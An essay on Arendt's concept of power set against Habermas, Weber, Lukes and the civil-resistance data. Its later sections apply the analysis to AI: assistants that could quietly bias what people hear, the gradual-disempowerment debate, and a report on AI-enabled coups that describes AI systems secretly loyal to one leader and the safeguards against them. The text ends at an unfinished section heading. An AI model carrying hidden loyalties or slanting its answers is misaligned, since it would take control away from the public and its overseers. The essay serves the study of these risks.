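Habermas returned to Arendt's idea in *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, and developed it into a theory of the constitutional state. Flynn explains the theory in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy* (2004). Citizens generate communicative power when they reach agreement in free discussion. Officials use administrative power to carry out decisions. Social power is the ability of privileged interests to get their way, and the state should keep it from interfering illegitimately. Law turns communicative power into administrative power, since citizens' reasons shape legislation and officials act legitimately only as far as legislation authorises them. A tax inspector can therefore give orders and impose fines, even though these would be out of place in a discussion, as long as the tax law resulted from free discussion among citizens.

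Parliaments and the wider public have different jobs in this scheme. People debating informally are good at noticing problems because they are under no pressure to decide. A parliament can decide, but it has to justify its decisions, and it may not notice a problem until people outside raise it. Habermas also made room for regulated bargaining alongside moral and practical argument, which partly includes the strategic action he had found missing from Arendt's concept. Verovsek thinks Habermas also moved closer to Arendt on disagreement in these later works, since he now stressed that citizens can come to understand one another without reaching a consensus.

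The sociologist Hauke Brunkhorst thinks Arendt had already moved some way towards Habermas's position. In a text based on a 2006 lecture, he argues that by the time of *On Revolution* she no longer strictly opposed power to violence and had added a structural concept of power to the one she based on action, though she never acknowledged the change.

Flynn finds a crucial ambiguity in the new theory. Habermas sometimes seems to use "communicative power" for the force that arguments have in informal debate, and sometimes for an institution's power to make binding decisions. In the first sense, citizens can have communicative power even while parliament ignores them, but in the second they have only influence until parliament acts. On both readings, Habermas's citizens mostly supply reasons to people who will act for them, whereas the power of the tenants in the rent strike lay in what they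 did together.

He also wrote that communicative power can develop only in "undeformed public spheres". If he was right about structural violence, few public spheres have ever met that condition.

### Who shapes the conversation?

Habermas's first book already described how, by the late nineteenth century, economic elites could deform the public sphere by using their ownership of newspapers and other forums to manufacture public opinion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Reason and Communication* (2026), Fuchs considers Habermas's framework essential for understanding newer distortions too, including those of digital authoritarianism.

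An AI system that answers people's questions resembles the agent's newsletter in some ways, and it may be harder to contradict. Every tenant reads the same newsletter, so anyone who knows the law can point out the mistake at the meeting. If sixty tenants each ask an assistant in private whether they may withhold rent, none of them hears what it tells the others, and they could easily miss a slight bias in all the answers. The company behind the assistant could have introduced the bias on purpose or be unaware of it. A system that drafts the wording for a group to agree on, as Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" does, would offer a more direct way to influence the result.

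The same thing could happen to a whole population. A follower of Arendt would ask whether people can still organise and act together, and would conclude that they still have power if they can. A follower of Habermas would also ask who decides what the assistants tell them. Asking the people themselves wouldn't settle it, because they would sincerely say they had made up their own minds.

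## Does history support Arendt or the realists?

Habermas shared Arendt's belief that no government lasts unless people think it legitimate. Political realists, who regard conflict and coercion as permanent parts of politics, are less sure. They would expect a ruler with enough loyal gunmen to survive considerable public contempt. Several critics, not all of them realists, think Arendt defined power in a way that leaves such rulers out. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "power" and partly about how governments survive and fall. Political scientists have compiled a record of more than six hundred uprisings that bears on the second question.

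### Getting one's way

Weber defined power as the chance to get one's way even against resistance, no matter what that chance rests on. Arendt took his definition from another author's book, and her version leaves out the word "even". This makes the definition sound narrower than it is, as if Weber meant only cases where someone resists.

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber quoted Trotsky's remark that every state is based on violence, and agreed with it. But he added that violence is the means peculiar to the state, though not its normal or only one, and he asked why people accept a ruler's claim to obedience. His answers were custom, devotion to an exceptional leader and belief in the law. This brings him closer to Arendt than her quotations of him suggest. The main difference is that he thought anyone who goes into politics must be ready to use violence and answer for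 the results.

The British political theorist Steven Lukes objects to how Arendt uses the word "power". In *Power* (2021), first published in 1974, he holds that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He considers Arendt's definition defensible but less useful than his own, because it covers the power to do something and ignores power over somebody. It therefore leaves out conflict, along with the question that has mostly interested students of power, which is how some people secure the compliance of others by overcoming or preventing their opposition. Lukes also thinks cooperation can be described without Arendt's definition. When people affect one another without a conflict of interests, he calls it influence.

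One of Lukes's examples is Baltimore, where an earlier study described how the mayor and business leaders deflected Black residents' demands by making appointments and setting up task forces. Lukes thought this account superficial because the inactivity of leaders and the sheer weight of the city's institutions had also kept Black residents out of politics, and for a long time had kept them from even trying to enter. Nobody has to act in concert to cause this, so someone using Arendt's definition might find no power at work.

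That is a fair criticism of the definition, but Arendt did not overlook conflict as much as it suggests. In a passage that Lukes himself quotes, she attributed slavery to the masters' organised solidarity. She knew that people can act in concert at the expense of others. She called the result domination and reserved "power" for the dominators' ability to act together.

Lukes's vocabulary also has a gap. In the rent strike, Lukes would have to say that the tenants merely influence each other in the laundry room, and that they exercise power only once the landlord starts losing money. But the landlord loses money because of what they agreed in the laundry room, and anyone who wants to predict whether he will lose money next month has to look at what happens there. Lukes (2012) later partly conceded the point in an encyclopedia entry, which lists the collective power to achieve shared goals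 as another way of identifying power and notes that power over others often involves this collective power.

### What violence can build

Arendt held that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it". Keith Breen disagrees in *Violence and Power* (2007), arguing that politics can't be cleansed of violence. Menge (2019), in *Violence and the materiality of power*, takes up Breen's related point that people who act together usually form a particular group with its own interests, which may exclude others and need not treat its own members as equals. Police officers who break up a march, for example, are acting in concert, as the marchers are.

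Menge agrees with Arendt that power and violence are different. A robber with a gun who gets a wallet only because nobody happens to intervene has been lucky. To have lasting power, she needs other people to back her or at least put up with her. Menge points out that arguments like this prove only that violence alone isn't enough to create power, whereas Arendt concludes from them that violence can play no part in creating it.

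Menge thinks people's ties to one another need support from material things. He borrows an example from the sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, who compared human societies with troops of baboons. Baboons have alliances and ranks, but they have to keep renegotiating them face to face. Humans can make theirs last with walls, uniforms and written contracts. Arendt remarks on small groups ruling large empires, and Menge replies that such groups would need the means to do so. The fifteenth-century Portuguese, for instance, had ships and navigational instruments that let them communicate halfway around the globe.

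Arendt's mutual promises only partly solved the problem of how power lasts between meetings. The tenants' separate bank account helps to keep their agreement going when they aren't meeting, which a show of hands can't do.

Menge thinks that violence can have a similar effect. In the early twentieth century, photographs and films of lynchings circulated widely in the United States, and the historian Amy Louise Wood argues that white spectators gained a sense of racial dominance from watching them. But violence doesn't reliably have this effect. Crowds at public executions in eighteenth-century France often pitied the victim and sometimes revolted, and Americans later used pictures of anti-Black violence to campaign for civil rights laws. Arendt could reply that the onlookers supplied the power in each case, by going along or refusing to, and Menge would probably agree. But the spectators of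 a lynching may have come to act together partly because of the violence, so Arendt's claim holds only if "creating" power means creating it unaided.

Kautzer (2019) argues in *Political Violence and Race* that Arendt takes the violence of law and the state for granted without theorising it, and reserves her criticism for dissidents, above all the Black Power movement. Anyone who adopts her distinctions may therefore neglect state violence that upholds white rule and accuse those who resist it of breaching the peace.

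This criticism is partly unfair. Arendt cites the gassing of students at Berkeley as an example of imperial violence spreading back to the home country, and the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago as an example of violence by people who were losing power. Bernstein also quotes her view that violence in racial conflict is the logical consequence of racism, which she regarded as an explicit ideology.

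But her examples of state violence are mostly moments of crisis, because she believed that violence appears where power is in jeopardy. Under segregation, the police in the American South used violence routinely for decades while white people's power was secure. Arendt does say that governments use violence against criminals and rebels as a last resort, but she describes these people as individuals who refuse to be overpowered by the consensus of the majority. She doesn't ask what the majority had agreed to do to them, and Kautzer is right that this takes a great deal for granted.

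### Prague and the limits of Gandhi's method

Arendt conceded the realists' main point about who wins. She wrote that violence can always destroy power, and that when the two meet head-on, the outcome "is hardly in doubt". She had never been a pacifist, and Bernstein recalls that in the 1940s she called for a Jewish army to fight Hitler.

Arendt's textbook case of power and violence in their pure states was Czechoslovakia. In August 1968, the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded the country to end the reforms of its Communist leader, Alexander Dubček. Czechs and Slovaks took down street signs, argued with tank crews and kept radio stations going in secret, but hardly anyone fought. Arendt thought that such an invader would immediately look for collaborators who could give him a native power base. The Soviets did look, but at first they found nobody credible and had to send Dubček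 back to Prague after arresting him. By April 1969 they had got him replaced by the more compliant Gustáv Husák, and the Communists stayed in power until 1989. The case is less pure than Arendt says, since an invading army also acts in concert, but it fits her view that such domination is difficult but possible.

She was blunter about Gandhi, writing that if his nonviolent resistance had met Stalin's Russia, Hitler's Germany or even prewar Japan instead of England, the result would have been massacre and submission. This strongly supports the realists, since it makes India's independence depend on the character of its enemy. Arendt added that the English had good reasons for their restraint, because a constitutional government that rules by violence abroad may end up ruling by violence at home, and it loses power by doing so.

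Her verdict on Gandhi may be too confident. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she had recommended the story of Denmark to students who wanted to learn what nonviolent action could do against a far better armed opponent. In 1943, Danes helped most of the country's Jews escape to Sweden, and Arendt thought that their open resistance had shaken some of the German officials stationed there. Denmark's case suggests that even the worst regimes depend on officials who can waver. It doesn't prove that Gandhi could have beaten Hitler, since Denmark was a small country that the Germans had reasons to treat gently.

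Arendt also claimed that a victor who substitutes violence for power loses power himself. This is harder to check, because she didn't say how soon the loss would come. The Soviet Union lasted another twenty-three years after it invaded Czechoslovakia.

### Words and facts

History can't settle how to define power. When a president falls because his police stop obeying him, Arendt would say that he has lost his power and Weber would say that he has lost his chance of getting his way, but both would be describing the same event. Lukes calls power an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people will always dispute its proper use because every definition carries moral and political commitments. There can still be good reasons to prefer one definition, such as that it draws attention to laundry rooms or to Baltimore.

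What rulers depend on is a question of fact. Arendt argued that superior weapons help a government only while its forces obey. If she was right, governments should be much more likely to fall when their forces refuse orders on a large scale, and should usually survive armed uprisings when their forces stay loyal. Her talk of "the people's support" suggests a stronger claim, that a government can't withstand an open challenge once most of the population has turned against it. A realist could reject this stronger claim and still accept the one about obedience.

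### Counting campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), the best-known attempt to collect the evidence, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede, so the list leaves out the American civil rights movement. A campaign counted as a success if it had a discernible effect and reached its stated goal within two years of ending. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

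These figures compare two ways of opposing a government, and Arendt never said that armed movements lack power, so the figures do not show that she was right. She thought that the Vietnamese guerrillas, being well organised, were much more powerful than the Americans.

The data on defections are more directly relevant to Arendt's argument. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded whether a regime's security forces had stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, excluding routine individual desertions. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, such defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. They occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

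So soldiers matter, as Arendt said, but almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may change sides even when soldiers don't, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. This fits Arndt's reading of Arendt, in which a regime's power base includes civilian collaborators. The successful armed campaigns fit Arendt's view less well. She thought governments had absolute superiority over armed opponents as long as their forces stayed loyal, but about two-thirds of these campaigns won without large-scale defections. Some of their opponents were probably colonial powers, which could withdraw with their armies intact, as France did from Algeria.

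The comparison has weaknesses, several of which Stephan and Chenoweth point out themselves. Researchers may never hear of a nonviolent movement that a government crushes early, so the list probably contains too many successes. Each campaign appears in the data only once, for its peak year, which makes it hard to tell whether a regime fell because its soldiers defected or the soldiers defected because they could see it falling. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but they found no significant effect.

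Crabtree and Holbein (2026) replicated and extended the study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and got unstable estimates. They conclude that the evidence from different countries doesn't clearly show that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, though they don't think that nonviolence backfires. This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends nonviolence because of the original figures, but less of one for Arendt, who expected nonviolent movements to lose whenever a government was able and willing to massacre them.

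Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded, much as before. But since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, down from a peak of 65% in the 1990s, and the rate for violent ones had fallen to 8%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This is a different group of movements, so the two figures don't show a further fall from 34% to 10%.

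Realists would probably explain this by what governments do. In an earlier study that Waging Nonviolence (2017) describes, Chenoweth suggested that regimes had become better at keeping elites loyal, infiltrating and dividing their opponents, and asserting their legitimacy. Peace Science Digest reports from the same research that mass killings are not the reason. Between 1955 and 2013, 23% of nonviolent campaigns suffered mass killings, compared with 68% of violent ones, and such killings had recently become rarer. More limited lethal violence had become more common, and 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 had experienced it. Still, rulers who work this hard to keep elites loyal are acting as though Arendt were right that they depend on other people's support.

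By 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% since 2010. Movements held too many demonstrations and too few strikes. More than half had violent fringes, up from about a third. They also organised online, which brings out a crowd quickly but leaves it badly equipped to plan, negotiate or keep going. Organising online also makes movements easier to watch, increasingly with AI.

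If Chenoweth is right, the decline is poor evidence against Arendt. Arendt distinguished people who turn up from people who stay together, so a million marchers who then go home may have less power than a few thousand dockworkers with a strike fund.

### Beijing and Belgrade

In the spring of 1989, students occupied Tiananmen Square to demand political reform, and on some days around a million people filled the streets in support. The government declared martial law on 20 May. Crowds surrounded the first army columns on their way into the city, gave the soldiers food and argued with them. The troops withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the demonstrators. For two weeks, events in Beijing looked rather like those in Budapest in 1956.

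The leadership removed Xu, who later went to prison, and assembled troops from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, the troops shot their way to the square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more. A few days later, Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, met the commanders and praised them.

Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, lost an election and would not accept the result, so hundreds of thousands of people converged on Belgrade in October 2000. Chenoweth cites Serbia as a case in which security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. Part of the crowd stormed the parliament building and set it on fire, and Milošević resigned the next day.

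The refusal was partly arranged. The night before, Zoran Đinđić, an opposition leader, had met the commander of a feared special police unit, who promised that the unit would not intervene. Habermas's criticism implies that Arendt had no word for this kind of bargain. It also wasn't a lasting basis for acting together, since men from the same unit helped assassinate Đinđić in 2003, when he was prime minister of Serbia.

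Both governments had plenty of weapons, and both outcomes depended on whether armed men would use them. That supports Arendt's narrower claim, but it doesn't explain why the soldiers in Beijing fired and the police in Belgrade did not. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a movement may have less leverage when social, cultural or linguistic differences separate it from its opponents. Many of the soldiers who entered Beijing in June came from far away, whereas the police in Belgrade had just lived through the same election as the crowd and knew who had won.

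Beijing is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim about popular support, although nobody knows how many Chinese people outside the cities supported the students. The demonstrators persuaded the first soldiers they met, and even a general refused his orders, but the party found other soldiers and generals and has governed China ever since. If the victory reduced the party's own power, as Arendt would have predicted, the loss has been hard to see for thirty-seven years. One of her followers might answer that the party won back people's support by making them richer. That is plausible, but violence gave the party the time to do so.

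## Can each person become more able while people together lose power?

The rulers in Beijing and Belgrade both depended on other people's cooperation, as does almost anyone who wants to get something done. AI is beginning to change that. One person can use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to do work that used to take a team. If people have stayed together partly because they needed each other's help, they may lose something that none of them would miss while working alone.

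The argument runs as follows:

1. AI adds to what each person can do alone, which is strength.
2. Power exists only in groups that keep together.
3. People keep together partly because they need one another to get things done.
4. AI removes much of that need.
5. So people's power can shrink while the strength of each of them grows.

Arendt didn't make this argument, but she thought a person could be strong but powerless. In *The Human Condition*, she wrote that whoever isolates himself "forfeits power and becomes impotent, no matter how great his strength". She also thought arts and crafts could flourish under a benevolent tyrant who left his isolated subjects undisturbed. Such subjects might be very skilled and still unable to act together.

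The second step is Arendt's definition. The first is less secure, because she defined strength as independent of others, and someone whose abilities depend on an AI company's product loses them when the company closes her account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, also gives reason to doubt the first step. It predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, and that these teams could win by being more efficient even if their work reflected human values less well. A person's output could then rise without her getting more of what she wants. But AI clearly does make people more able at many tasks, so the argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4.

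### Do people keep together because they need each other?

Arendt would probably have resisted step 3. In *On Violence*, she called power "an end in itself", as peace is, because it "precedes and outlasts all aims". In *The Human Condition*, she criticised the old assumption that political communities owe their existence to material necessity. She found it in Plato, whose city begins because nobody is self-sufficient, and step 3 seems much like his account. She called this view materialism and thought its basic error was to overlook that people show who they are even when they are concentrating entirely on some material object. For Arendt, the impulse to act comes from natality, and neither necessity nor usefulness explains it. On Markell's reading, power itself keeps people together after they have acted.

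Most of these objections concern what power is for and where action comes from, whereas step 3 concerns what brings people together and keeps them coming back. A family may sit down to dinner because everyone is hungry, yet value the conversation far more than the food. If they have all eaten separately, they might not have that conversation.

Arendt's account allows for this. She took the word "interest" literally, as something that lies between people and can therefore bind them together, and she thought that most action and speech concerned some worldly matter of this kind. In the rent strike, the broken boiler lies between the tenants. If each tenant's AI system could get her own heating repaired by threatening the landlord with a well-drafted lawsuit, nobody would need to meet in the laundry room. The tenants would have heat, but they wouldn't know which neighbors to call when the landlord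 sold the building.

There isn't much evidence yet on how often this happens. One case comes from hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games, a practice called decompilation. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes a website created in 2024 to track their projects and help the community grow, with progress bars that encouraged volunteers to keep going. In October 2026 the site's founder announced the end of the public index. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that AI had made an extremely difficult task trivial, and McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, adds that some decompilation communities have given up.

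This looks like a small example of steps 3 and 4, but the founder gave a somewhat different reason. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), he complained that "bad actors" were abusing the open-source projects. Abuse can drive volunteers away even if they still need each other.

AI has hardly weakened some other groups. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, but people still join chess clubs to play each other. Step 3 is therefore more plausible for groups whose members mainly want a result. Political groups are usually mixed. Some of the tenants, for example, only want hot water, while others have found that they enjoy running the group.

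Step 4 has a limit that matters a great deal in politics. AI can replace a neighbour's legal knowledge but not her refusal to pay rent. The landlord worries because forty tenants are withholding their rent, and a tenant with forty AI agents still withholds only one tenant's rent. So AI reduces people's need for each other's help much more than their need to act together in large numbers.

This doesn't rescue them entirely, because people often find the numbers they need in groups they formed for other reasons. Many of the workers who went to the barracks in Budapest in 1956, for example, presumably knew each other from the factories. If AI does the work that used to bring such people together, they may still need each other in a crisis but have no easy way to start acting together.

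### Being needed and acting together

A simpler worry is that AI will make people unnecessary to those who employ or govern them. People would then lose leverage, the influence they have because others need their cooperation and they could withhold it. They lose power in Arendt's sense when they can no longer act together. Her description of the craftsmen's market shows that people can have leverage without this kind of power. The craftsmen want each other's products, but each acquired his power of exchange in isolation, and they meet as producers rather than as people who act in concert.

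Either loss can occur without the other, as four real groups show:

| | Others need their cooperation | Others can manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| **They act together** | American screenwriters on strike in 2023 (leverage and power) | The Jarrow marchers of 1936 (power without leverage) |
| **They do not act together** | Soviet citizens under Stalin (leverage without power) | The villagers of Marienthal in the early 1930s (neither) |

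The screenwriters had a union, and the studios needed scripts. They went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI.

Jarrow was a shipbuilding town in the north-east of England whose shipyard had closed. About two hundred men marched to London with a petition asking for work. They couldn't strike, since they had no jobs, but they stayed together for nearly three hundred miles. The prime minister refused to see them.

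Marienthal was an Austrian village that lost its textile factory around the start of the Depression. Sociologists who went to live there found that the villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books and were less active in clubs and politics. This is some evidence for step 3, though the villagers were also very poor, and people with capable AI systems need not be. In both places an employer had stopped needing people, but only the people of Marienthal largely stopped doing things together, so it seems that a loss of leverage doesn't determine what happens to power.

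Soviet citizens had only weak leverage, because refusing to work was dangerous. Arendt wrote that Stalin's terror required every kind of organised opposition to disappear, and that anyone a person met might be an informer. She thought the most convincing explanation for the state's retreat from terror after Stalin was that his officials had realised more of it would paralyse the whole country, though they had little reason to fear an insurrection. If she was right, people who couldn't organise still restrained their rulers, because the rulers couldn't run the country without their work.

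### A city that needs twenty people

A hypothetical city government has 400 staff and stalls if 150 of them refuse an order. AI then takes over so much of the government's work that it needs only 20 staff, while every resident's own output triples.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff employed | 400 | 400 |
| Staff the city needs to carry out an order | 251 | 20 |
| Refusals that stall the city | 150 | 381 |
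| Output of each resident | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the mayor orders her staff to cut off the water in a district that voted against her, and 160 of the 400 refuse. Before AI, the order fails. With AI, it succeeds, because the city needs only 20 people and 240 are still willing to work. The share of the staff who must refuse to block the order has risen from 37.5% to just over 95%. Residents produce three times as much as before, but this doesn't help them prevent the shutoff.

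The staff have lost leverage, but not necessarily power. If the same 160 people meet, argue and refuse together, they act in concert in both cases, though they achieve less in the second. They would lose power too if the city dismissed 380 of its staff and those people stopped meeting because they no longer shared a workplace. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether they would stop, because that depends on step 3.

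Dismissing people could also give the remaining staff more leverage. If the city kept 20 people and needed all of them, any one of them could stop its work by refusing. But the mayor could choose those 20 for their loyalty, and she could replace anyone who made trouble with one of the 380 experienced former employees.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this sort of change could happen to all of humanity. They think people could permanently lose control of their future without the sudden takeover that many writers on AI risk imagine, even if AI improves step by step and no AI system plots against anyone.

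The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though not always fairly. People bring this about explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper calls this implicit alignment and suggests that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

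A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because she has earned wages herself. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for more than a century. If AI does the work, most of that money will no longer go to workers. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. People who expect automation will also have less reason to learn a trade, which speeds up automation.

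Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A destructive ideology could do only limited harm when it needed living believers to spread it, but AI systems could produce and spread ideas that are bad for every human community. States have also needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might neglect its citizens, as some oil states do, and automated police would have no conscience that could lead them to refuse orders.

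The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence falls. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before but marginal within modern states. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people could struggle even to survive. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, and people might live under laws that no human could understand.

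The paper gives several reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state would correct each other. Influence between them can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. The same incentives to replace people also operate in all three. And a remedy in one can create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can spend again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

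Nearly all of this is about leverage, or about a dependence that has its effect even when nobody threatens to withhold anything. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowered people as unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and a solitary billionaire could do both without having any power in Arendt's sense. They come closer to her concern when they suggest that AI could help states make coordination harder and break up unrest before it spreads. They also expect AI companions to take over the roles of colleagues, advisers and partners, which resembles step 4, but they mainly discuss how this would affect culture. So the paper supports the claim that people could become richer and matter less, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that they would stop acting together.

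### Who would lose?

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he points out that a lone individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, and that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against humans. This is a good reply to fears of a conspiracy, but the paper doesn't assume one. Individuals today also benefit from belonging to a large population that employers and governments need, and the paper is about what happens when that whole population becomes unnecessary.

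Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a more detailed critique. Davidson accepts that wages could disappear and that states would then have less reason to look after their citizens. But some people would still own capital, AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He therefore expects wealth and control to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. He finds it hard to see how this group would lose control too if AI systems do what its members want, especially since truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that outcomes in which everyone loses, despite well-behaved AI, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

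Kulveit answered in a comment, *Also very rough response*, that owning something on paper may not mean much. Property rights and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so people would depend on the state more. Davidson asked why they would, since they already depend on it completely. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it explains why being needed matters even to people who own shares.

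Kulveit's other example is weaker. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends it, and Kulveit infers that someone can keep formal control while quietly losing real control. Another commenter objected that the loss was not quiet, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. English kings lost control largely to organised opponents, which is closer to Arendt's view of politics than to a gradual drift.

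For most people, these two outcomes differ less than the dispute suggests. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether the last few owners would lose control, but both describe a future in which ordinary people have lost most of their leverage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a similar problem when it rates human agency from 0 to 1, and it acknowledges that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people.

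The criticism most relevant to Arendt's kind of power comes from the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, and they say little about people organising to resist. For example, the Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI today, including the screenwriters' strike.

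Jedlička's historical examples don't prove that resistance works, and he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The paper also partly answers him by arguing that companies and states will use their growing influence to weaken opposition. But he has found a force that works against step 4. AI may remove people's need for help with their work while giving them a common grievance, which is a new reason to act together. He adds that the workers it displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. They would have to organise while their employers still need them, as the screenwriters did when they went on strike.

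## Would automated soldiers and police free rulers from needing people?

The screenwriters could strike because the studios still needed scripts, and Arendt thought rulers had always needed people too. "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed," she wrote in *On Violence*. She thought only robot soldiers, which did not yet exist, could end the advantage that power has over violence. They would take people out of violence altogether and might let one man at a push button destroy anyone he liked.

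Arendt took the idea from the British engineer M. W. Thring, who predicted in 1968 that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a few years. He was wrong about the timing. A few pages earlier she had ridiculed people who forecast by extending present trends, so it is a little surprising that she let this forecast qualify her theory.

Arendt didn't usually think that better weapons changed much, because governments have always been far better armed than their subjects, who have beer bottles, Molotov cocktails and a few guns. The outcome depended on whether armed men would use the weapons they had, as it did in Budapest and Belgrade. A robot soldier is a different sort of improvement because nobody has to be willing to fire.

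### Whom a tyrant needs

Arendt's hardest case was the totalitarian ruler whose main instrument is torture. He needs people to do the torturing, and they need a network of informers to tell them whom to arrest. The secret police and their informers are his power base. They may be a small part of the population, but they act in concert, and he can't rule without them.

Her other case was slavery, which she thought rested on the masters' solidarity. She cites Xenophon, who wrote that the citizens of a Greek city served as one another's bodyguards against slaves and criminals. Plato makes the same point with a story in the *Republic*. A god carries a rich man off to a desert with his family and fifty slaves, where no free neighbour can help him. The man is terrified, and has to flatter his slaves and promise them their freedom.

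If the god had also left him a dozen reliable armed robots, the man could have slept soundly. He would have had no more power in Arendt's sense than before, since nobody was acting with him, but he would no longer have needed it. Facial recognition cameras might similarly make up for a ruler's shortage of informers.

### Terror and paralysis

The man in the desert would still need his slaves to fetch water. Arendt thought tyrants run into a similar limit when they rule by terror, which she distinguished from violence. Terror is the form of government that arises when violence has destroyed all power and then stays in control. An ordinary dictator attacks his enemies, but a ruler by terror also attacks his friends, including his former executioners, because he is afraid of anybody's power.

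She thought this defeats itself by paralysing the country, as Stalin's officials eventually realised. She recommended Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's novel *The First Circle* for its picture of how nothing works under such a regime. Many of its characters are imprisoned engineers and scholars whose skills the secret police need. They work on a telephone that nobody can tap, and help identify a man from his voice on a recorded call. When one of them, a mathematician, turns down a new secret assignment, the police send him to the labour camps, where they can't use his mathematics.

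If AI could do this work, the police wouldn't need the prisoners. Terror would do a ruler much less harm if frightened, suspicious subjects no longer slowed down the factories and ministries. It might also be less useful to him. On Arendt's account, he turned on his supporters because he feared their power, and a ruler who relied on machines would have fewer supporters to fear. So automation could remove the main restraint on terror along with one motive for it, which would leave his subjects in danger if he had any other motive.

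### A staff loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, who doubted that everyone would gradually lose control to AI, is more worried that a few people will take control on purpose. He, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. Much like Arendt, they start from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI could replace these people with systems that answer to a single leader, who would no longer have to win anyone over before a coup. Strikes afterwards might achieve little, because AI would do the strikers' work, and the leader could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him.

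Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since many people will press for them to follow the law. But leaders can stretch the authority they already have. A head of state who commands the army has a plausible reason to want its machines to follow his orders. In a war or other emergency, officials may deploy these machines before anyone has settled what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. The head of an AI company might also build systems that are secretly loyal to him, or keep the best ones for himself.

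They propose several safeguards. Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties, and independent auditors should look for such loyalties. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments should use several suppliers for military systems, and companies should share their most capable AI with more people, including legislators and oversight bodies.

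Most of these measures bring back the need for several people to agree. If an order has to pass through five officers, each of them can refuse it, as soldiers could before. This preserves Arendt's check on rulers, but far fewer people hold it. Davidson and his colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. They still think the safeguards are worthwhile, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

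The danger they describe depends on machines that can do physical as well as office work. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below a dollar. But they concede that robots must improve much more before they can match people at every task. Until then, a ruler whose ministries run on AI will still need people for physical work such as repairing power lines.

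### Cameras in China

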